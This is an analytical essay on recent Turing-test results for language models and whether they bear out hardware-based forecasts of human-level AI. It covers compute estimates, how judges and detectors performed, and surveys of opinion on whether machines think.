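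| Task | Human answers judged human | Machine answers judged machine | Detectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions for pictures | 67% | 46% | 0.57 |
| Word association | 58% | 47% | 0.53 |
| Conversation | 66% | 47% | 0.57 |
| Main colour of a picture | 55% | 61% | 0.58 |
| Naming objects in a picture | 53% | 63% | 0.58 |
| Eye movements over a picture | 63% | 50% | 0.57 |

The judges did slightly better than guessing on every task. Many of the machines were old and weak by the standards of 2026. In conversations between two machines, judges called BlenderBot human 67 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for conversations between two people. A newer model, GPT-4o, attempted all six tasks and scored between 0.44 and 0.56.

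These results are weak evidence about Turing's game, because the judges read finished conversations on set topics and could not ask questions. Zhang and colleagues also ran a live version in which a judge questioned a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo, then decided which was which. Being able to ask questions let the judges identify GPT-3.5 every time, even though it had been one of the better imitators in the finished conversations and had come close to passing.

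Some of that failure came from how the developer had set up the model. When judges asked about politics or violence, it might refuse and say that it was an AI program. It also discussed advanced chemistry and physics too easily, and its replies were not timed like those of people typing on phones. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the test using LLaMA-3-70B with its safeguards switched off. In 188 games with 28 participants, judges were no longer always right, but they did better in longer conversations. As with the persona prompt, changing the model's behaviour altered the result without a faster computer.

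### Gullible judges and human-seeming machines

People have complained for years that the Turing test measures how gullible the judges are. The usual example is Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that fooled about a third of the judges at an event in 2014, enough for the organisers to announce a pass. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy with limited English. Port explains in *Tehisaru tajub kaasroboti inimlikkust päris inimesest ehedamana* that critics thought the judges forgave a child for awkward answers they would have held against a machine.

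Judges chose ELIZA as the human 23 per cent of the time, and many of those who did gave reasons. Some found it sarcastic, or too rude to be an AI system. They expected modern chatbots to be polite and eager to help, and ELIZA wasn't. The result therefore doesn't just show that judges were gullible enough to mistake ELIZA for a clever conversationalist.

The same results show why the test is a poor measure of intelligence. GPT-4o can write programs and explain physics, while ELIZA mostly turns the user's words into questions. Yet the two had almost the same win rate, which intelligence can't explain. GPT-4o's low score and the high score of GPT-4.5 with a persona both make more sense if judges compare each witness with what they expect of people and of machines. Jones and Bergen similarly describe the test as one of "humanlikeness".

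They think a machine can't win the three-player version through style or superficial tricks alone, though superficial mistakes can make it lose. To win, it has to seem more human than a real person who is answering at the same time. Their claim seems too strong for a conversation of eight messages, in which a machine that gives short, casual replies may have to show very little understanding. The reasons judges gave for their verdicts were also mostly about manner.

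Better judges might raise the standard, but the evidence is mixed. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots made people reliably more accurate. Zhang and colleagues found that 33 AI experts were better than other people at recognizing machine answers but no better at recognizing human ones. Telling judges after each practice trial whether they had been right brought small gains that were not statistically significant. Neither study tested interrogators with long practice at live questioning, who would be the natural choice for a demanding test.

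Simple computer programs detected differences that people missed. A classifier trained on human and machine-written captions correctly labelled 83 per cent of the machine-written ones and 72 per cent of the human ones, beating the human judges on both. It had seen far more examples than the judges, and it did worse than they did on this task when limited to the same small number. In conversation, BlenderBot was the hardest system for people to detect and the easiest for the classifier. A machine's text may therefore contain statistical traces of its origin even when human judges cannot tell it from a person's.

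Researchers disagree about how much a pass proves. A February 2026 comment in *Nature*, which appears in part in Conffab's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), said it now looks as if machines can show flexible, general competence well enough to pass as human, as Turing had asked. An August article in *Science* instead urged researchers to stop judging AI by whether it can imitate, match or replace a person, according to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026). The tests by Jones and Bergen support the *Nature* claim about passing as human, at least in a short chat. They are much weaker evidence of general competence, because so few judges tested for it.

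### A different date for each version

Kurzweil expected some of this confusion when he predicted in 1990 that early reports of a pass would start decades of argument. Those reports came a few years later than he forecast, and the argument has begun.

The versions of the test so far give quite different dates.

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Judges wrong at least 30 per cent of the time after five minutes | Eugene Goostman in 2014, by its organisers' count |
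| Person and machine together, five minutes, with persona | LLaMa-3.1, released in 2024, and GPT-4.5, released in 2025 |
| The same, 15 minutes | LLaMa-3.1 and GPT-5, with Prolific participants only |
| Person and machine together, five minutes, without persona | GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 failed with students |
| Two-hour interviews under the Kurzweil–Kapor rules | Open until the end of 2029 |

A machine may also be able to pass before anyone runs the experiment that shows it. LLaMa-3.1 was available in 2024, but the 15-minute result did not appear until 2026. If someone had written the persona prompt and organised the games sooner, the model would have passed sooner on the same hardware.

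Home hardware with Moravec's brain-equivalent speed went on sale in early 2025, if a graphics card's arithmetic is counted generously. Goostman passed about eleven years earlier, the first persona passes came within about a year of the hardware, and a pass under the wager's rules might come several years after it or not at all. At recent rates, $1,000 of computing is still about ten years from reaching Kurzweil's higher figure, so every pass in the table came before the hardware he specified. A close match between a hardware date and the date of a Turing test pass therefore means little unless the forecaster specified both the brain's speed and the test's rules in advance.

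A pass may not be permanent. Jones and Bergen point out that results could change quickly as people revise what they expect of machines and of one another. Judges who have learned to distrust a slangy, introverted teenager might easily catch GPT-4.5, even though the model would be the same.

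## How much computing did the passing systems use?

Of the models that passed Jones and Bergen's tests, only LLaMa-3.1-405B has a published size, so it allows the most direct test of the hardware thesis. OpenAI has not said how large GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reports that LLaMa has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model is dense, meaning it uses every parameter for every token.

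### Running the model for five minutes

For each token, the model multiplies every parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total. These two operations per parameter come to 8.1 × 10^11 FLOP per token. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast language models can produce text, also counts the operations that compare each token with earlier ones. The figures below leave these out because they add only about 2 per cent in a short chat.

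The published transcripts give an idea of how many tokens a game involves. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, reused them to test whether software can pick out the human witness, and they reprint the persona prompt and one pair of conversations. The prompt has about 1,100 words, mostly news and rules of the game, or roughly 1,500 tokens. The longer conversation has 14 messages and 92 words. A generous allowance is 2,000 tokens for the prompt and 200 for the conversation:

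- Operations: 2,200 × 8.1 × 10^11 = 1.8 × 10^15 FLOP
- Average speed over 300 seconds: 6 × 10^12 FLOP/s

LLaMa's computing speed during the game was about a seventeenth of Moravec's figure for the brain and less than a hundredth of Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s. At Carlsmith's speed, a brain would perform as many operations in two seconds as LLaMa did in the whole game.

About nine-tenths of the work is reading the prompt, so the result depends heavily on how the operator handles it.

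| Assumption | FLOP/s | Share of 10^14 | Share of 10^15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt read once, five-minute game | 6 × 10^12 | 6% | 0.6% |
| No prompt, because further training has taught the model the role | 5 × 10^11 | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Prompt and conversation reread before each of seven replies | 4 × 10^13 | 40% | 4% |
| 1,000 tokens of hidden reasoning before each reply | 2.5 × 10^13 | 25% | 2.5% |
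| 15-minute game with 22 messages | 2 × 10^12 | 2% | 0.2% |
| Peak speed, if the prompt and first reply take nine seconds | 1.8 × 10^14 | 180% | 18% |

The last row matters because a judge will not wait five minutes for an answer. According to the prompt, replies are delayed by about 0.3 seconds per character and most messages should be under 30 characters, which leaves about nine seconds for a reply. A computer that began processing the prompt when the first question arrived would have to run faster than Moravec's figure during those nine seconds. But the operator can have it process the prompt before the game, and then a short reply to a short question needs only about 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s.

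The choice of brain estimate matters more than any of these assumptions. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives a range of 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain and uses 10^16, which is about 1,700 times LLaMa's average. The lowest estimates based on the retina are between 10^12 and 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s, which would make LLaMa slightly faster than a brain.

Memory was a greater obstacle to home use than speed. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 810 gigabytes, about 6,500 times the storage Turing thought would be enough for the imitation game. The 2025 graphics card that reached Moravec's speed could do the arithmetic for more than a dozen of these chats at once, but holding the model would take 26 such cards. Storing each parameter in four bits would reduce this to seven cards, perhaps with some loss of quality.

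Companies therefore run models of this size in data centres, whose total speed is a poor guide to how much computing one conversation needs. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) points out that one model on one cluster of processors might serve as the virtual friends of a hundred different people.

### Training the model

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) uses the same rule and explains that it covers two passes through the network. The forward pass makes a prediction, which takes two operations per parameter. The backward pass works out how to change each parameter to improve the prediction, and takes about four. For LLaMa, this gives:

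6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same total, although it may have used the same formula. The figure covers only the main stage of training, in which the model learned to predict text. It excludes the later training that taught the model to follow instructions, and the trial runs Meta used to choose the design and data mixture.

A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 3 × 10^22 FLOP a year. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, uses the same conversion. Over thirty years, such a brain would perform about 10^24 FLOP, so training LLaMa took about forty times as much computing.

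| Model | Training compute, FLOP | Thirty-year lifetimes at 10^15 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 0.3 |
| PaLM, 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 3 |
| GPT-4, 2023 | about 10^25 | 10 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 40 |

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives the figures for GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, and *GATE* gives the one for GPT-4. Developers had passed one lifetime of computing by 2022, but this was not an obvious turning point for the Turing test. In one of the earlier three-player tests that Jones and Bergen cite, judges still identified ChatGPT-4 as the machine more than 90 per cent of the time, though a better prompt might have changed that result.

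The number of lifetimes also depends on the estimate of the brain's computing speed. Training LLaMa would have taken as much computing as 400 human lifetimes at Moravec's 10^14, but 0.4 at 10^17, the top of the range in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*.

A model built only for small talk might need less training. According to Meta, half of LLaMa's training text was mathematics and reasoning, computer code, or languages other than English. Jones and Bergen's judges seldom tested mathematics, reasoning or code, and the persona speaks only English. Leaving out all of this text would at most halve the training, and it might make the model worse at conversation.

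Better data could reduce training compute further. In *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* (2026), the data company DatologyAI reports that its small models needed 4 to 10 times less training compute than comparable models to get similar scores across several languages. The same reduction would bring LLaMa down to between four and ten lifetimes. But the tests were multiple-choice, and the reduction may not carry over to conversation.

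### Why a slow machine needed so much training

LLaMa can run below the brain's speed and still need more computing to train, because it learned from far more language than anyone hears. A person who listened to speech at 150 words a minute, day and night, for thirty years would hear about 3 billion tokens. Meta's training text was about 5,000 times as long.

| | FLOP per token | Tokens | Total FLOP |
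|---|---|---|---|
| Brain at 10^15 FLOP/s, listening for thirty years | 3 × 10^14 | 3 × 10^9 | 10^24 |
| LLaMa in training | 2.4 × 10^12 | 1.56 × 10^13 | 3.8 × 10^25 |

The brain performs about 120 times as many operations per token as LLaMa's training did, but the training covered so much more text that it used more operations in total. The comparison is rough, since a brain also sees, moves and does much else while it listens. The brain also starts with a structure shaped by evolution, whereas LLaMa's parameters were learned from scratch.

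A developer cannot wait thirty years for a model, and completing this training in three months would take about 5 × 10^18 FLOP/s, as much as 5,000 brains at Carlsmith's figure. A computer running only at the average speed used in the five-minute game would need 200,000 years. But a model is trained only once, and LLaMa's training took as much computing as about 21 billion of these games.

### The same model with a different prompt

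The persona prompt greatly raised the win rates of both LLaMa and GPT-4.5. The persona description is only about 140 words long, and the rest of the prompt is mostly background that the models also received in the no-persona version. Reading the description adds about 8 per cent to the computing in a game. The persona may also reduce computing elsewhere, because it includes an instruction to keep most replies under five words.

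The models' parameters stayed the same, so their training and the speed of the hardware cannot explain the difference. A computer fast enough to run a capable model can still fail the test without the right instructions. But the prompt would only help a program that had already learned how a bored 19-year-old writes. Jones and Bergen picked these models because they did best in a pilot study, so the results don't show how little training a model needs to pass with a good prompt.

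Hager and colleagues found that the persona also misled a language model acting as judge. Claude Opus 4.6 picked out the human in 96 per cent of pairs when the machine had no persona, but in only 59 per cent when it had one. Letting Claude reason for longer barely changed its overall accuracy, which was 77.6 per cent with no extra reasoning and 77.9 per cent with the maximum. GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies on statistical patterns in the wording, was right 89 per cent of the time, and the persona hardly affected it. The persona prompt evidently changed the machine's manner without removing those patterns, and extra inference compute did little to help a judge that relied on manner.

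The prompt had a large effect on the win rate but probably a small one on the date when models passed the test. Jones told UC San Diego that it is "relatively easy" to prompt these models to be indistinguishable from people. Meta released LLaMa-3.1 in July 2024, and the reprinted prompt includes news from as late as March 2025, so finding a prompt and organising the games took at most about eight months, a small delay in a forecast covering several decades.

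In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, in Finnish in May 2026. They gave the model the description of the experiment that the human players received, asked it to write the imitator's prompt, and added only a rule about answer length. They expected it to fail, because models are trained on relatively little Finnish and spoken Finnish differs markedly from written Finnish. Of the 36 judges, 17 correctly identified the human, 16 chose the machine and three were too unsure to count. Many took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person, and judgements based on language were wrong more often than right.

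This pass is less secure than those in English. The study had so few judges that its result is compatible with people being right twice as often as they are wrong. It also had no weak program like ELIZA to show that the judges could detect a poor imitator. The result does suggest that a better model can supply some of the insight that Jones and Bergen had to put into their prompt. If more training compute made GPT-5.2 better at this, part of the apparent software contribution could eventually come from hardware. OpenAI has not published the model's size or training compute, so nobody outside the company can check.

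### ELIZA and GPT-4o

GPT-4o without a persona had almost the same win rate as ELIZA, despite using far more computing. ELIZA dates from the 1960s, when AI programs ran on computers of about 1 MIPS. LLaMa's average speed in the chat was about six million times that. GPT-4o's size is secret, but it is the same general kind of program as LLaMa.

In *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, Dolan (2026) reports Bergen's explanation that the real issue in the test "isn't raw brainpower". GPT-4o did far better in an earlier study, where it had a persona and judges questioned one witness at a time.

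The tie with ELIZA therefore doesn't show that computing is irrelevant. A faster computer would only make ELIZA give the same replies sooner, and no prompt could teach it to discuss video games. GPT-4o, unlike ELIZA, could improve without any change of hardware. Among the software judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 identified ELIZA every time, unlike the human judges. GPTZero, which was trained to detect language models, was right about ELIZA only 59 per cent of the time.

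### Smaller and newer models

A 70-billion-parameter model needs about a sixth as much computing per token as LLaMA-3.1-405B. Zhang and colleagues used a model of that size, LLaMA-3-70B, in their second live test, and it did not clearly pass. If a model of that size did pass, it could do so at about 10^12 FLOP/s, a hundredth of Moravec's figure.

Designs that use only part of the network for each token could reduce the requirement further. DatologyAI describes a 2026 model, Trinity Large, that has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion at a time. By the same arithmetic, it would need about 2 × 10^11 FLOP/s for the five-minute game, and its training on 17 trillion tokens took about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, little more than a brain's lifetime of computing. Jones and Bergen did not test it, but if it passed with a suitable prompt, their finding would hold with a thirtieth of the computing for both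 running and training.

Some published forecasts still assume that machines will need far more computing than this for harder work. *GATE* assumes that the most demanding tasks in the economy will take at least 10^24 FLOP a year, or about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s. It starts from Carlsmith's figure and raises it, on the view that the brain is highly efficient. The assumed rate is 5,000 times what LLaMa needed for a chat, which is a reason not to treat a pass in a short conversation as evidence about everything a brain can do.

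### The three readings of the hardware thesis

LLaMa's pass is strong evidence that a machine does not *need* 10^14 operations a second to pass a short Turing test. The main weakness of this evidence is that the students' results do not rule out that they could often tell LLaMa from a person. GPT-4.5 passed more convincingly, but its size is unknown. To reach 10^14 FLOP/s in the same game, it would have to use about 7 trillion parameters per token, 17 times as many as LLaMa.

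A defender of the claim could answer that machines should be compared only with the part of the brain that handles conversation. If that part is 1 per cent of the brain, as Drexler supposed for translation, Carlsmith's 10^15 becomes 10^13, which is close to LLaMa's speed. This may be right, but it changes the figure on which the forecast was based. Dividing the required speed by a hundred makes the hardware date about ten years earlier if computing power doubles every 18 months.

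The figures are even stronger evidence against the claim that enough speed is *sufficient*, in the strong sense that the program soon follows. By Bostrom's account, the fastest computer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second. Two doublings later, around the end of 2000, the date Turing had named, a supercomputer with enough memory could have run LLaMa's side of the conversation. But the model didn't exist until almost a quarter of a century later, and no computer in 2000 could have trained it.

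Moravec does have a good case for hardware as a *predictor*. Home computers arguably reached the speed he estimated for the brain in the decade he named, within about a year of the first persona passes. He also expected training to happen on factory computers perhaps a thousand times as powerful, or about 10^17 operations a second. One of these would have taken 12 years to train LLaMa, and about fifty could have done it in three months. He was right that training would happen on much more powerful hardware, but he underestimated the scale.

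The match may still be a coincidence. If the speed needed to hold a conversation had determined the date, home computers would have been fast enough about four doublings earlier, near the end of 2018. Moravec's figure was too high for the task, and he did not estimate training compute, so the two errors may have partly cancelled. Larger budgets and better algorithms, which his formula omits, also did much to make the training possible. A ten-year window placed at random in the fifty years after 1998 would have contained the event about one time in five. The same method had also already failed when Moravec used it in the 1970s.

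Even so, cheaper computing probably did bring the date forward. OpenAI spent more than $100 million on training GPT-4. If chips had stopped getting cheaper in 2015, the same run in 2023 would have cost at least $1.6 billion, assuming that computing per dollar in fact doubled every two years, or $4 billion if it doubled every 18 months. Few investors would have paid that much before anyone knew how well the product would work. Falling prices mattered mainly because they made training affordable to large companies, and the amount of computing that $1,000 buys was only an indirect measure of that.

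## Do people now speak of machines as thinking?

Turing's second prediction was that people would come to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Whether it has come true depends on how people talk about machines, how they treat them and what they believe about them, not on a judge, a time limit or the price of a computer. The evidence on these three points is mixed.

### Talking, treating and using

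The cultural adoption thesis has at least three versions. In the *language* version, the milestone arrives when people ordinarily say that machines think or understand. In the *practice* version, it arrives when people treat machines as minds, for example by confiding in them, whatever words they use. In the *use* version, it arrives when very many people use the machines.

The use version is the easiest to satisfy. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. Forty-nine per cent used chatbots, up from 33 per cent two years earlier, according to Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026). Users mainly looked things up.

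Wide use implies neither of the other versions, because people can use a machine without supposing that it thinks. A person can look something up in a chatbot as they would in a timetable. Recommendation systems already select much of what people watch and buy, and few users would call them minds.

In *Has AI Succeeded?*, the computer scientist and philosopher Rapaport (2026) comes close to equating trust in a machine's answer with the belief that it has a mind. He suggests that anyone who accepts the AI summary at the top of a Google search has acted as a judge in a Turing test, because they have treated the summary as equal to a knowledgeable person's reply. But people also accept a calculator's answer without thinking that the calculator has a mind. In Rapaport's own example, Google merged two men named David Alan Grier, an actor and a professor, into one. Someone who believed the result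 would have trusted a machine too much, which is what worries Rapaport, but would not necessarily have thought it had a mind.

### Three views of why opinion would change

Rapaport argues that whether we take a system to be intelligent matters more than what intelligence really is. He compares a Turing test to a television cooking competition, where the winner is the chef whose dish the judges prefer, and there is no independent standard of good cooking to overrule them. We also judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without inspecting their neurons.

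He then splits Turing's forecast into two parts. He says the "use of words" has altered, because ordinary people now talk to machines, ask their advice and keep them as companions. "Educated opinion" is, in his words, "at the very least, divided".

"Computer" once meant a person who did calculations, and by 1950 Turing had to distinguish human computers from digital ones. The meaning of "think" might widen similarly to cover what both people and machines do. Or people may stop caring whether the word is literally true, just as they say "smartphone" without believing that the phone is smart. Only the first change would show that educated opinion had moved.

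Rapaport gives priority to the judge's response, but he weakens that position by listing 18 abilities that a careful judge should look for, including planning, caring about truth and having a model of the world, and concluding that language models lack many of them. The list would be unnecessary if the judge's response settled the matter. Some of the list also became outdated quickly, as he expected. He wrote in January 2026 that language models only react and cannot make their own plans, but by then AI agents were completing tasks that would take a person several hours.

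Moravec expected people to accept machines as thinking as the machines performed better. He also thought that performance depends on computing power, so acceptance would come some time after the hardware improved. He expected engineers to be the last to agree. Turing had given a reason for this in 1948, in a passage that Rapaport quotes. He said that we are less tempted to see intelligence in a machine once we have found out the rules of its behaviour.

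With language models, however, the engineers don't know the rules either. Leon Bergen, a linguist and computer scientist at UC San Diego, told the university's Erika Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful". The New World's *Was the Turing Test always meaningless?* says that AI researchers and company heads are among the people most easily fooled.

Gonçalves reads the prediction historically, as part of Turing's propaganda for machines that learn. Turing thought critics would concede only when someone produced such machines. He also regarded a machine that merely followed a prepared script as a kind of cheating, "almost on a par with having a man inside the machine". On this reading, educated opinion changes because machines learn, and computing power is not enough to change it. Turing acknowledged that engineers might have enough capacity and still fail to find the right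 program.

Gonçalves concludes that language models have passed the test, because they learn from experience and can seem human to ordinary people. In an interview with Arantes (2025), *We are already living in one of the futures*, he said Turing forecast that thinking machines would seem natural to the most educated people. That forecast goes beyond passing the test, because a machine that learns could exist for years before educated people agreed that it thinks.

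### Words in newspapers and research papers

Phrases such as "AI said" and "we asked AI" became markedly more common in news writing soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares the six months before the release with the six months after, using nearly 400 sentences that seemed to describe AI in human terms.

This is only weak evidence that writers think of AI as a mind. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a verb like "says" can suggest a speaker who means something by it, but people also use "says" for things without minds, as in "the clock says noon."

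A larger study, *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, covers 18,032 articles about AI that 15 news outlets published between 2022 and 2024. Of these, 1,631 were mainly about language models. In that group, 45.5 per cent presented the technology as an agent, something that acts, but only 8.8 per cent, or about 140 articles, explicitly described it as having mental powers. None described it as having emotions.

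Turing forecast that people would be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted, and explicit denials were rare too. Only about 6 per cent of the sentences with a language model as their subject denied that it was an agent. But journalists seldom wrote that a machine thinks, so there was little to deny, and the low figure doesn't show that they have stopped objecting.

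Scientists' language has also shifted, though not by much. *AnthroScore* (2024) introduced a measure that uses a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit a sentence better than "it" in place of a term such as "language model". *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) applies this measure to research abstracts that mention language models. The share that describe the models in human-like terms rose from just over 40 per cent in January 2023 to 48 per cent in December 2024. But "natural language understanding" has been the name of a technical field for decades, so a specialist can write "understanding" without believing that the program understands anything.

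In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such words change beliefs. Between January and May 2026 they gave articles about AI to US residents recruited online, and analysed answers from 815 who had read them carefully enough. Some people read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Similar pairs of statements described recommendation systems. Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, how well safety testing works and whether AI is good for society.

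The human-like wording made little or no difference to their answers. A separate set of articles warning of catastrophe did change readers' views, so the experiment could detect a change. Readers of the catastrophe articles also described a chatbot in more human terms afterwards. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that years of exposure to human-like wording might have an effect that one sitting did not. Still, if people can read that machines think without changing their minds about them, counting words in newspapers is a poor way to measure opinion.

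### What people say they believe

The best recent survey covered subjective experience rather than thinking. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and a representative sample of 825 US adults in May 2024. They defined subjective experience as having one's own point of view on the world, which includes perceiving things and feeling pleasure or pain. Some respondents estimated the chance that AI would have it by certain dates, and all of them were also asked for the chance that it never would.

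| AI has subjective experience | Researchers, median (mean) | Public, median (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| In 2024 | 1% (12%) | 5% (16%) |
| By 2034 | 25% (34%) | 30% (36%) |
| By 2100 | 70% (61%) | 60% (58%) |
| Never | 10% (29%) | 25% (37%) |

The means for 2024 are much higher than the medians because a minority in each group gave high probabilities. The typical respondent thought no machine had experiences yet but one probably would by the end of the century.

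The evidence only slightly supports Moravec's expectation about engineers. The typical researcher was slightly more doubtful than the public that AI had experiences in 2024, but researchers were also less likely to say that it never would.

A machine might think without feeling anything, so these answers do not directly test Turing's prediction. Most of the public thought a machine would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. Most researchers did not think so for any of the abilities on the list. As machines take on such work, members of the public will have to either credit them with experience or stop thinking the work requires it. Moravec's theory assumes they will credit machines with experience.

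Pollsters have also asked how people want to treat machines. The Lion's *Poll* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 2,585 people by Noble Predictive Insights. Among registered voters, 77 per cent said AI should always be treated as a tool under human control, 11 per cent said advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood, and 12 per cent were unsure. Even among people aged 18 to 29, only 21 per cent favoured eventual rights.

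This counts against the practice version in law, but it doesn't measure whether people believe machines think. Someone can believe that an animal thinks and still oppose giving it legal personhood. Dreksler and colleagues found something similar when they asked about machines that respondents were confident had experiences. Strong majorities wanted to hold such machines accountable for their actions, but support for giving them civil and political rights was among the lowest of any item on the list.

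In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), TechSpot reports, 76 per cent of the 475 respondents thought that adding computing power and data to current models was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or surpasses human cognition. About two-thirds of the respondents worked in universities and just over half were in North America, according to The Decoder.

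The result shows that many researchers rejected a simple form of the hardware thesis, that more computing is enough. They may still have believed that existing machines could think. AAAI published the result in March 2025, the same month Jones and Bergen released their results for GPT-4.5, and Dreksler and colleagues had finished their survey ten months earlier, so we can't learn from either how experts reacted when machines began to pass controlled tests.

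### ELIZA and acceptance without ability

People were already treating a program as a mind in the 1960s. Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology experimented with the program, ELIZA, between 1964 and 1967. In its best-known form it played a psychotherapist, and some users believed it was really analysing them and asked to be alone with it.

The computer scientist Alan Kay, who knew Weizenbaum, described Weizenbaum's shock that a short session with a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people", as Communications of the ACM reports. Writers now call this tendency to credit a program with understanding it lacks the ELIZA effect.

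Rapaport describes a user who typed to ELIZA as if he were Hamlet. Near the end of the conversation, the program repeated an earlier remark, and by chance the two sentences together suggested a new idea about the play. This impressed the user, although he had done all the thinking himself.

*LLMorphism* (2026) suggests that this comes from a habit of inferring a mind from fluent replies. The habit was reliable for most of history, when only people produced flexible, meaningful language, but it is unreliable with machines. People even see intentions in films of moving triangles and circles, which use no language.

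People who react in this way may not believe what their behaviour suggests. Audiences weep over puppets they know are made of wood. Rapaport discusses Simon Coghlan's argument that people respond to machines in the same way. Rapaport replies that we already know a puppet has no mind, whereas an ELIZA user may not have decided whether the program has one. A request for privacy suggests that the user is doing more than playing along, though a person might also want privacy to write a diary.

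On either reading, the practice version gives a date in the 1960s, at least for some users. AI programs then ran on computers of about 1 MIPS. This kind of acceptance came before the ability it was supposed to recognize, so hardware reaching the brain's speed can't have caused it. ELIZA also didn't learn. If Gonçalves is right that only learning machines could persuade educated people, then the changes Turing predicted in the use of words and in educated opinion must have different causes.

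### Educated opinion after the tests

By February 2026, language models had passed several short versions of the Turing test. That month *Nature* published a comment by Bergen, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, and the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, arguing that machines with general intelligence already existed. They said a machine need not be perfect, master every subject, work as a brain does or surpass people to count as generally intelligent, since no individual meets all those standards.

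They then looked for evidence at three levels. The lowest is ordinary conversation, as in a Turing test. The next includes gold-medal performance in academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. They judged that the best models had reached the first two levels, and that we credit other people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

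Philosophers soon contradicted them in the comments under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Tim Maudlin raised the old objection that a large enough table of prepared answers could hold any typed conversation without being intelligent. Gonçalves had already cited Stuart Shieber's calculation that even a table using the information capacity of the whole known universe would run out in less than a minute of conversation. Maudlin thinks size is irrelevant, because the example shows that good answers do not logically guarantee intelligence. He is right about the logic, but the example does not show that people could build a machine that passes the test without some intelligence.

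His other argument is better. A shopper can usually recognize fruit at a glance, but should stop relying on a glance after learning that many people make convincing imitations. When another person speaks sensibly, we already know that a human brain is at work. Engineers have built language models to produce human-like text, so the same sentences from a model are weaker evidence of a mind. When another commenter asked Maudlin whether a good enough performance could ever persuade him by itself, he said no. People who hold that view won't be persuaded by Moravec's forecast, however fast computers become.

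Other critics attack the definition. Daniel Story points out that the four writers define general intelligence by the tasks people can do, then call it biased to require tasks that need a body. Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, accuses them of changing the historical meaning of AGI. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects to their shift from "general intelligence" to "AGI", but objects more to the question itself.

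The dispute shows that in 2026 nobody could say machines had general intelligence without expecting to be contradicted. Turing's forecast was about thinking, which is a lower standard. Someone could agree with Marcus about AGI and still agree with the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, whom Rapaport quotes: "You could say they are thinking, just in a somewhat alien way." A leading journal had also published the stronger claim, that machines have general intelligence, as a serious position. Rapaport notes that in the 1950s a standard American dictionary described machines as unintelligent by definition, and that most people no longer see a contradiction in the idea of a thinking machine. Educated people now disagree about whether machines think, whereas they used to call the idea absurd.

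### Acceptance as a dated milestone

The candidate dates therefore span about sixty years. Some of ELIZA's users treated it as a mind in the 1960s, newspapers began to write "AI said" much more often after 2022, and educated opinion was still divided in 2026. A hundredfold error about the brain's speed moved Moravec's hardware date by about a decade. Changing whose acceptance counts, and what they have to accept, moves the date much more.

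Using acceptance as a milestone would require naming the population, the question and the required share in advance, then repeating the survey for years. Turing called a Gallup poll an absurd way to settle whether machines can think, though this one would measure only what people believe. Asking whether machines "think", "understand", "feel" or "deserve rights" would give different dates, and opinion could also reverse. Even with a good series of polls, a forecaster would need to know how long opinion takes to follow performance. Some people accepted machines as thinking before the machines performed well enough, and others may never accept them.

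### Retiring or replacing the test

Some researchers would rather retire the Turing test than argue about when machines will pass it. At a Royal Society meeting in London in October 2025, held for the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper, the speakers largely agreed that the test should be retired. Their main reason was the ELIZA effect, people's tendency to attribute human understanding to computer programs. Wendy Hall of the University of Southampton said that Turing had overestimated human intelligence, because "it's incredibly easy to fool people". Sarah Dillon of Cambridge said that passing the test shows only that a machine can imitate some of a person's intellectual operations. Kay suggested that papers should have a half-life, and that the half-life of Turing's paper should be short.

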